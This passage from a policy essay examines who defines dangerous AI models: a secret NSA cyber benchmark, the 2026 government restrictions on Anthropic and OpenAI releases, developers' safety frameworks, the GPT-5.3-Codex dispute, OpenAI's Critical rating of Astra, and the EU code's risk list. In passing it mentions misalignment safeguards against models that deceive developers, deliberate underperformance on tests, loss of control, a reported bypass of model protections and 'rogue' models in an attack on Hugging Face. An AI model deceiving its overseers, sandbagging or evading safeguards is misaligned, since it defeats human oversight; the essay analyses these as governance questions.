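That is a little odd, because NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Commerce announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. The NSA was probably chosen because it knows more about hacking and can use classified material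 in its tests. But the civilian testers have more experience with AI models, and the order leaves them with an advisory role.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The government restricted two companies' models before the benchmark was due. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time as 5:21 p.m., although many news stories carry the next day's date. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company shut off both models for all customers.

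Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Anthropic said the letter did not detail the security concern, but the company understood it to involve a way of bypassing the models' protections. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models, so its motives are hard to guess.

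Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Accounts differ on whether this applied to both models. An opinion article in Business Standard says that Mythos 5 remained restricted to specific partners. But in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic names both models and promises to begin restoring access the next day. The notice is better evidence on the export controls, though Mythos 5 may have stayed limited to vetted customers for another reason.

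OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 but began with a limited preview at the government's request. The broad release followed on July 9, which some reports treat as the model's debut. The Next Web reports that the first group with access to the main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was roughly 20 "government-approved" partners. OpenAI's statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, says only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The public evidence doesn't settle whether officials approved the list or merely saw it, a difference that matters a good deal.

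OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. But after the broad release was approved, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive," as quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls these actions a "stark contradiction" of the order, which says that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing. That overstates the legal conflict, because Commerce used its separate powers over exports, and Section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers alone. The criticism is stronger when applied to incentives, because a company that has watched Commerce force a rival's product off the market will find it hard to refuse a request for voluntary review. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning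 Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June, calling the programme a de facto preapproval regime.

### What followed the August deadline

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House published nothing. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

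The next day, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework apparently doesn't define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

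If this account is right, the framework's category is narrower than the order's. Section 3 mentions only cyber capability, so it would treat two models with the same hacking ability alike. Under the reported definition, a model would be exempt from review if its developer planned to publish the weights. The exemption is strange because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall downloaded weights. The administration may have thought that reviews would slow American open models while Chinese developers ignored them. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

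Even the companies that attended the briefing seem unsure what the category covers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text. One source summarised the definition as the government telling developers, "you know what I mean". Such an informal understanding may work for companies that talk to officials every week, but Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

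*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. As of December 2026, neither the government nor any developer appears to have announced a designation. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate because OpenAI placed it at the highest level of cyber risk on the company's own scale in September, but the NSA's view of the model isn't public.

The administration's later announcements have been about a different arrangement, the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

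### OpenAI and Anthropic's reported lobbying

Before the August deadline, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly pressing for a wider review that would also require rivals such as Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to comply. They also raised alarms about Chinese open models and had discussed how government and industry could develop the evaluation. OpenAI has publicly argued for consistent federal testing, a milder position than the one its lobbyists reportedly took. An executive order that disclaims mandatory licensing couldn't bind every developer, so a universal duty would need a statute.

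Equal treatment is a reasonable goal. A model that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous whether its developer is first or fifth in the market. If review delays only the leaders by 30 days, a rival that was 60 days behind is then only 30 days behind. A slower developer's model that eventually matches Mythos Preview may also escape review because it may no longer be "state of the art". Defenders will have fixed some of the flaws by then, but probably not all.

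The case against the two firms rests on how officials wrote the framework. The National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which submitted joint edits (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026). Editing the draft gave the three companies a chance to favour tests they already run and security rules that would strain a smaller competitor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex process. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that only the big companies have read the rules.

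The reported framework excludes open models, and sources told Axios that it would probably also leave out many companies with less advanced systems. That result doesn't seem to favor OpenAI and Anthropic much, which counts against the idea that they dictated who was covered, though they could still have influenced the tests or the security rules. The White House could clear up much of the uncertainty about their role by publishing the draft and the companies' joint edits, neither of which needs to include a classified test.

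### What needs to be secret

Hiding the test tasks makes sense for two reasons. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail them and score just below the threshold for coverage. Foreign governments could also learn from the tasks which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it finds hard to stop.

These reasons don't apply equally to everything the administration has withheld. The White House could say whether open models are exempt, how long a developer waits for an answer and who qualifies as a trusted partner without helping anyone cheat on the test. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

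A published threshold, such as a 70% pass mark, would mean little to people who couldn't see the tasks. A list of designated models would be more useful, because outsiders could compare it with the results of public cyber tests. If the list included one company's model but not a rival's stronger one, they could ask the NSA to explain why.

Secrecy may also protect the test less well than it seems to, because developers can ask whether a model is covered while they are still building it. A company that asks about five successive versions, and learns that the fourth is not covered but the fifth is, has a fair idea of where the threshold lies. The largest developers could therefore learn more about the threshold than a startup that has only one model to ask about.

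### Independence from companies and from the president

AI developers do not fund the NSA or appoint its director, so it is more independent of them than most of the bodies that set definitions in the earlier cases. It still needs their cooperation to see a model. It also has an interest of its own, since an agency that wants early access to models has a reason to set a low threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5 directs security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

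The NSA has much less independence from the president, who chooses its director and can remove him. The agency is also part of the Defense Department, which Anthropic has sued for labelling the company a supply chain risk. The official who decides whether Anthropic's next model is covered therefore works for a department the company is fighting in court. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration.

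The June episodes don't show whether this has happened. Anthropic received an order and lost its newest products for more than two weeks, while OpenAI received a request and kept a limited release. The difference could be due to hostility towards Anthropic, or to the fact that Anthropic's models were already public when officials learned of a possible bypass, while OpenAI's was not yet out. The Center for American Progress is deeply suspicious of the administration but accepts that the administration's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the government's reasons.

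The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres don't depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities. But the Defense Department, which sponsors several of the candidates, would choose them, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that Representative Trahan wants a civilian-led system. That would take the decision away from the Defense Department, which is in dispute with Anthropic, though a president can pressure civilian officials too.

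A better check on political direction would come from people the president can't dismiss. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. Judges and the congressional intelligence committees can examine classified evidence in private. Either could compare the models the NSA designated with those it passed over, without publishing any test questions.

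## Developers' own danger categories

The NSA's test for a dangerous model is secret, but the leading AI developers publish theirs in safety frameworks. Each framework sets a capability threshold for each risk the developer names and ties safeguards to test results. To write one, a developer has to judge which disasters are plausible, how much capability would make one much more likely, which tests would detect that capability, and how much protection is enough. Some of these judgments now have legal force because California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

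### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed up to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Those without a safety framework agreed to publish one before a summit in France in early 2025. Each framework would explain when a severe risk became intolerable and how the company would keep risk below that point. In the most extreme cases, a company would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

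The companies still set the thresholds themselves. According to the UK government, they would take input from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate", so a company could choose whom to ask and ignore the answer. At the end of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds for severe risks. But in late 2026 OpenAI's leaders were still proposing that developers adopt common limits, so nothing governments have done since the summit has replaced the companies' own categories.

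### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy that the company first published in December 2023. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm
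- measurable: tests can follow the ability closely
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm comes at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it

Each category has two capability thresholds: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create an unprecedented kind of danger.

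| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological weapon through connected equipment without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and executes new attacks from a general goal |
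| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model needs them during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. Until the company has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

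Using 2021 as the baseline for biological help is a good choice. If OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, the danger could grow a little at a time without any single model making a significant difference. Other parts of the definitions are much vaguer. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what makes a target "reasonably hardened", so two people could agree on what a model did but disagree on which level it reached.

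OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, having decided beforehand which scores suggest that a threshold may be near. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders. A high score alone doesn't determine the group's conclusion, because the group weighs all the evidence and can ask for a deeper study. Its recommendations go to top management, which can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside testers take part only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it.

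### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracked persuasion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its Critical level, which was content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. The April 2025 revision stopped tracking persuasion, along with nuclear and radiological dangers. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological dangers a "research category", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels, but did not do the same for persuasion.

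OpenAI argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing AI-generated content. It added that its rules already ban political manipulation and that it investigates influence operations. It also said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't say which of the five criteria they fail.

Political persuasion probably fell short on severity and irremediability. A campaign that swings an election could do enormous damage, but it would be hard to attribute thousands of deaths to it, and the damage would usually build up slowly enough for people to respond. OpenAI's definition of severe harm fits weapons and cyberattacks better than politics. Mowshowitz accepted that much of the response had to come from society, but he didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking persuasion.

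In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more informative because giving money is stronger evidence of persuasion than telling a researcher that you have changed your mind.

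This evidence bears on OpenAI's criteria that a risk be measurable and net new. It shows that researchers can measure persuasion against a demanding human standard. It also suggests that the risk is net new, which under OpenAI's definition covers harms that older tools could not have caused at the same cost. A campaign can run AI conversations far more cheaply than it can hire expert canvassers.

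The study provides much less evidence about severity. Suppose a canvasser persuades 2 people in 100 to give. A system nearly three times as effective would persuade almost 6. That would greatly improve a charity's finances, but it is far from convincing almost anyone. Giving to a good cause also differs from acting against one's own interests. If opposing campaigns used equally persuasive systems, their effects might partly cancel out.

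The preprint appeared 14 months after OpenAI removed persuasion, so it can't show that the company ignored the evidence in 2025, but it does weaken the case for leaving persuasion out now. OpenAI reserves its research categories for abilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and an ability to out-persuade experts seems to fit that description.

Persuasion has since returned as a listed risk, "harmful manipulation", in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. But OpenAI sets no levels for that risk, calls the approach "exploratory", and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. This preference has some merit, because an influence operation depends on how many accounts somebody runs and what they post, which a test before release won't reveal. But Hackenburg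 and colleagues' work suggests that a developer could at least test how persuasive a model is in conversation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High for cybersecurity. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes this as a precaution. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three tests, but OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High.

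The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI associates with that skill, it scored 87%, against 90% for the new model. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so if both models had the same number of attempts, the gap was about three attempts out of 102. If the CVE-Bench score determined the category, a slightly different pass mark would have put both models in the same one.

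The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections against a model that deceives its developers or otherwise works against their intentions. The claim depends on one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. For a model rated High for cyber capability, one column requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But in the next column, OpenAI describes the risk that such a model could get around its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

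Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards apply only to a model with both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed the model lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

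The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

The wording seems to favour the Midas Project, though not overwhelmingly. A reader would expect any condition to appear in the safeguards column, and none does. The framework also lists evidence that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously as one way to show that a company has protected itself against a misaligned model. That suggests OpenAI should have made its case about autonomy as part of the required safeguards, not as a reason to skip them. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already called cybersecurity "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment", but the remark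 is too brief to settle whether autonomy is a further condition.

OpenAI's best argument is based on the purpose of these safeguards. The risk column mentions autonomy when explaining why cybersecurity has them and the other categories don't. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with that ability is High in any category, so the drafters clearly considered models that have both.

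The required protections apply to OpenAI's own large-scale use of the model, not its release to customers, so a full answer also depends on how widely OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex in February and what protections were in place. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

### When the law enforces a company's own text

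Legislators usually write the standard in a safety law, but under SB 53, officials compare a large developer's conduct with the developer's own document. A definition that OpenAI's staff wrote for a company policy can therefore determine whether OpenAI's conduct is legal. Leaving out misalignment safeguards may be illegal if High cyber ability alone requires them, but is lawful if autonomy is a further condition.

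Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the law's demands very low. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when it needs to, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. That is fair, but the law also creates some bad incentives. A developer that had never promised misalignment safeguards could not have faced this complaint. OpenAI might also have avoided it by being less cautious about rating the model High, since it admitted it had no definitive evidence that the model was.

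Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, a company would gain less from vague language. But a framework isn't a contract, and a judge might hesitate to impose a fine over a sentence with two reasonable meanings.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework, which it now identifies as its framework under SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's upper two cyber tiers use nearly the same words as High and Critical, but OpenAI attached no specific safeguard to either. The document also omits the disputed line about misalignment and the rule about halting development at Critical. Instead, OpenAI promises in general terms not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

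The newer document is stricter in one respect, because it uses roughly SB 53's definition of catastrophic harm. That is a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says that it still uses the Preparedness Framework and that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The attorney general could perhaps cite that statement to argue that both are binding. Even so, OpenAI's most specific promises are in the Preparedness Framework, which it doesn't present as its legal framework.

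### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models. Its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which concerns significant help with known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns help with novel ones.

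In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because the model might save a well-funded laboratory months of work on a known disease without enabling it to design a new one.

But this judgment depends heavily on separating the thresholds by novelty. If Anthropic had separated them by how much harm a skilled group could do with the model's help, Mythos 5 might have been in the higher category. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a finding that invites this objection.

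Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's best defence is that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead without making anyone safer. But a company without a clear lead is also under the most pressure to cut corners, so the promise no longer applies when it would be most useful.

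Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for much the same dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The two companies probably had similar evidence, so they may disagree more about what counts as severe harm than about the facts.

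### OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical

If developers drew categories purely to suit themselves, we would expect them never to put an important product in the most restrictive one. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face seemed at first to support the view that they do. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that Calvin and Johnston both thought the OpenAI models involved looked Critical. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about this.

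Johnston also noted that OpenAI might disagree because, although the models had exploited previously unknown flaws, it was unclear whether these covered "all severity levels", as one of the two tests for Critical requires. The incident seems closer to meeting the other test, which requires a novel attack on a hardened target from a general goal, but somebody would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was hardened and the attack was novel. OpenAI later confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High.

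Then OpenAI tested Astra, a stronger model that had played no part in the attack. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability and was pausing any work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also started with an ordinary account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system.

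As precautions, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the attack and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. When OpenAI began releasing the model on September 3, it initially restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

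This is good evidence against the claim that developers will always define danger to exclude their own products. The evidence is limited because OpenAI made the decision just after a humiliating incident, when many people were watching, and because a rating of Critical also signals to customers that the model is very capable. A restrictive rating that nobody expected and that had no advertising value would be a harder test of a company's honesty.

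OpenAI also decided what the rating required. Its 2025 framework did not yet specify safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It doesn't appear to have published a new version by December 2026. Instead, it described its safeguards in posts while preparing Astra for release, and then judged them sufficient. OpenAI announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after first saying it couldn't rule out Critical.

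The safeguards may still have been good. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into prohibited cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had not committed to a passing score beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the standard to fit Astra.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

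### For and against letting developers define danger

The best reason to let developers set these categories is that they see the evidence first. OpenAI reached its preliminary view of Astra on the night of August 6 and published it the next day. A European delegated act would still have faced months of scrutiny, and SB 53's definitions can change only when the legislature votes.

Developers also started early. OpenAI's first framework preceded SB 53 by 21 months, and the companies have borrowed from one another since. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for part of its five criteria and Anthropic's for the form of its reports. It also traces the idea of responsible scaling policies to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so not all of this expertise came from the companies. Having several frameworks also makes omissions easier to notice. If every developer had to use one list and it left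 out persuasion, comparing OpenAI's framework with Google DeepMind's would no longer reveal the omission.

However, a company can weaken a category as quickly as it can strengthen one, and OpenAI's April 2025 revision did some of both. It made AI self-improvement a category of its own, with clearer levels, and added research categories for dangers such as models that deliberately underperform on tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), was happy overall to see an update but complained that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI still provides for those tests if it plans to release a model's weights.

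Competition makes the weaker revisions more worrying. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, acknowledge the change publicly, find that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the last condition. The main protection is therefore the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI would make itself.

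Nobody outside OpenAI can veto a change to its Frontier Governance Framework. The company's lawyers oversee revisions, and its directors review the important ones. OpenAI promises to publish a list of material changes and its reasons within 30 days, which lets critics object, but only after the changes are made.

A company also controls the staff who apply its categories. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have little way to tell which account is right, or whether any reorganisation affected the decisions about Astra.

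Developers have begun to admit that acting alone is difficult. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable models may become. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its own pauses, and that it couldn't know whether they were applying comparable standards.

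The proposal would make it harder for one company to relax its thresholds because another had done so. But OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. It also wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pre-training loss and has the same drawbacks. Pachocki concedes that scores are also hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but nobody else can check them because it calculated them with internal code.

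## The list of risks in the EU code of practice

Developers in Europe already have a common list of dangers to test for, written by people outside the companies. The list is part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how a company can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission's July 2025 announcement of the final version.

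The act requires developers of models with systemic risk, mostly those above the 10^25 threshold, to assess and reduce that risk. It leaves much of the work of identifying the risks to the code. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

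Earlier drafts also included large-scale illegal discrimination. The experts took it off the mandatory list in March 2025, after Google and Microsoft asked them to.

### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office selected the experts, who served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The office looked for expertise, experience and independence, including the absence of financial interests, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024). Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani, who later led the writing of California's expert report, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

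These rules gave the chairs some independence from the companies but not from the Commission, whose AI Office appointed them, organised their meetings and gave them legal advice.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session on September 30, 2024. They came from AI developers, other businesses, civil society groups, universities and rightsholders such as publishers. Participants could comment in online meetings or send written comments within two weeks. The chairs' survey on the first draft received 354 submissions.

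Model developers could do all of this and also attend separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first took place on October 23, 2024, about three weeks before the first draft appeared. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that developers were the "main addressees" of the code. Developers also know which tests are practical, and a voluntary code is of little use if they won't sign it. But the workshops gave the regulated companies direct discussions with the drafters that other participants did not have.

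### From six risks to four

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six risks. A month later the chairs merged automated AI research into a broader risk, loss of human oversight, leaving five. They also narrowed "persuasion and manipulation" to harmful, large-scale manipulation. For discrimination, they excluded deliberate misuse and focused on a model's own tendencies, for example when many organisations use the model to make important decisions about people. The third draft, from March 11, 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list, and the other four risks remained mandatory in the final code.

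| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN attacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control or oversight | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Under loss of oversight | Under loss of control | Under loss of control |
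| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | If the developer finds it systemic |

Whether a risk is on the mandatory list affects what a company must do about it. The second draft required companies to set risk tiers for every systemic risk they identified, including a level they would consider unacceptable, and to say which safeguards applied at each tier. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the chairs' note on the third draft, which made tiers "mandatory only for selected systemic risks". A developer could still test for discrimination, but it no longer had to define an unacceptable level of it.

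The final code also requires companies to consider types of risk beyond those it lists, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide whether their model creates a systemic one. A developer can therefore conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it has to assess cyber offence regardless. The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out.

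Developers write their own risk tiers, even for the mandatory risks. The chairs wanted tiers that outsiders could compare across companies "where possible", but they did not set the levels. For example, they required every signatory to check whether its models could help with biological weapons, but let each one decide how much help is unacceptable.

### Why discrimination moved

Oliver and colleagues published the criteria behind their list. Some came from the act, which defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Others concerned the harm, such as whether it would spread quickly, be irreversible or allow a few people to do great damage. The chairs also applied practical criteria, asking whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether existing work had shown that testing was possible.

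The last of these criteria makes some overlap with developers' categories almost inevitable. Biological weapons easily meet it if several companies already test for them, but even a very serious danger may fail if nobody has studied it. The chairs had a fair reason for this criterion, since a duty to run tests that don't exist would achieve little. But it also made companies' past choices about what to study count as evidence for what the code should require.

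It doesn't explain why discrimination moved, since researchers and developers had been measuring bias in language models for years. A better explanation is the legal requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A weak model can't help much with a new weapon, but it can discriminate as badly as a strong one when it sorts job applications.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought this interpretation had led to the change and objected to it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

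Some of the act's negotiators agreed with CDT. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the responsible commissioner that voluntary assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy "was never the intention" of the final deal. The signatories were seven current or former members of the European Parliament and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during the Spanish presidency. They argued that the chairs had confused which models the stricter rules cover with which risks developers must assess. Capability helps determine which models are covered, but the developer of a covered model must assess every kind of systemic risk, whether or not greater capability makes it worse.

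The act's definition partly supports both sides, because it requires a link to high-impact capabilities but also lists effects on fundamental rights. The negotiators' memory of what they meant deserves some weight, though a court would start from the text. Their letter also overstates the loss for democracy, since one of its examples is election manipulation and large-scale manipulation was still on the mandatory list.

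Tech Policy Press reports another possible reason. A workshop participant described a need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules forbade naming speakers and the article doesn't identify this one, so it would be unfair to attribute the view to the chairs.

In a note in the second draft, the AI Office said the list might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every developer, including those that don't sign the code. That would have moved the decision from appointed experts to officials, but not back to legislators.

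The list had leaned towards catastrophic risks from the start. CDT (2024) complained that the first draft, which still included discrimination, favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms for which there was already evidence. After the third draft, a joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), warned that the change would also limit outside assessors, who would examine only the risks the company had identified. Even an entirely independent assessor might therefore not examine discrimination.

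### The complaint about privileged access

On April 30, 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on insider interviews and lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops.

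Other participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform, where people voted on which ones the organisers should take. They couldn't unmute themselves during meetings and could react to other speakers only with emojis. According to the groups' sources, participants never received minutes of the developers' workshops despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible.

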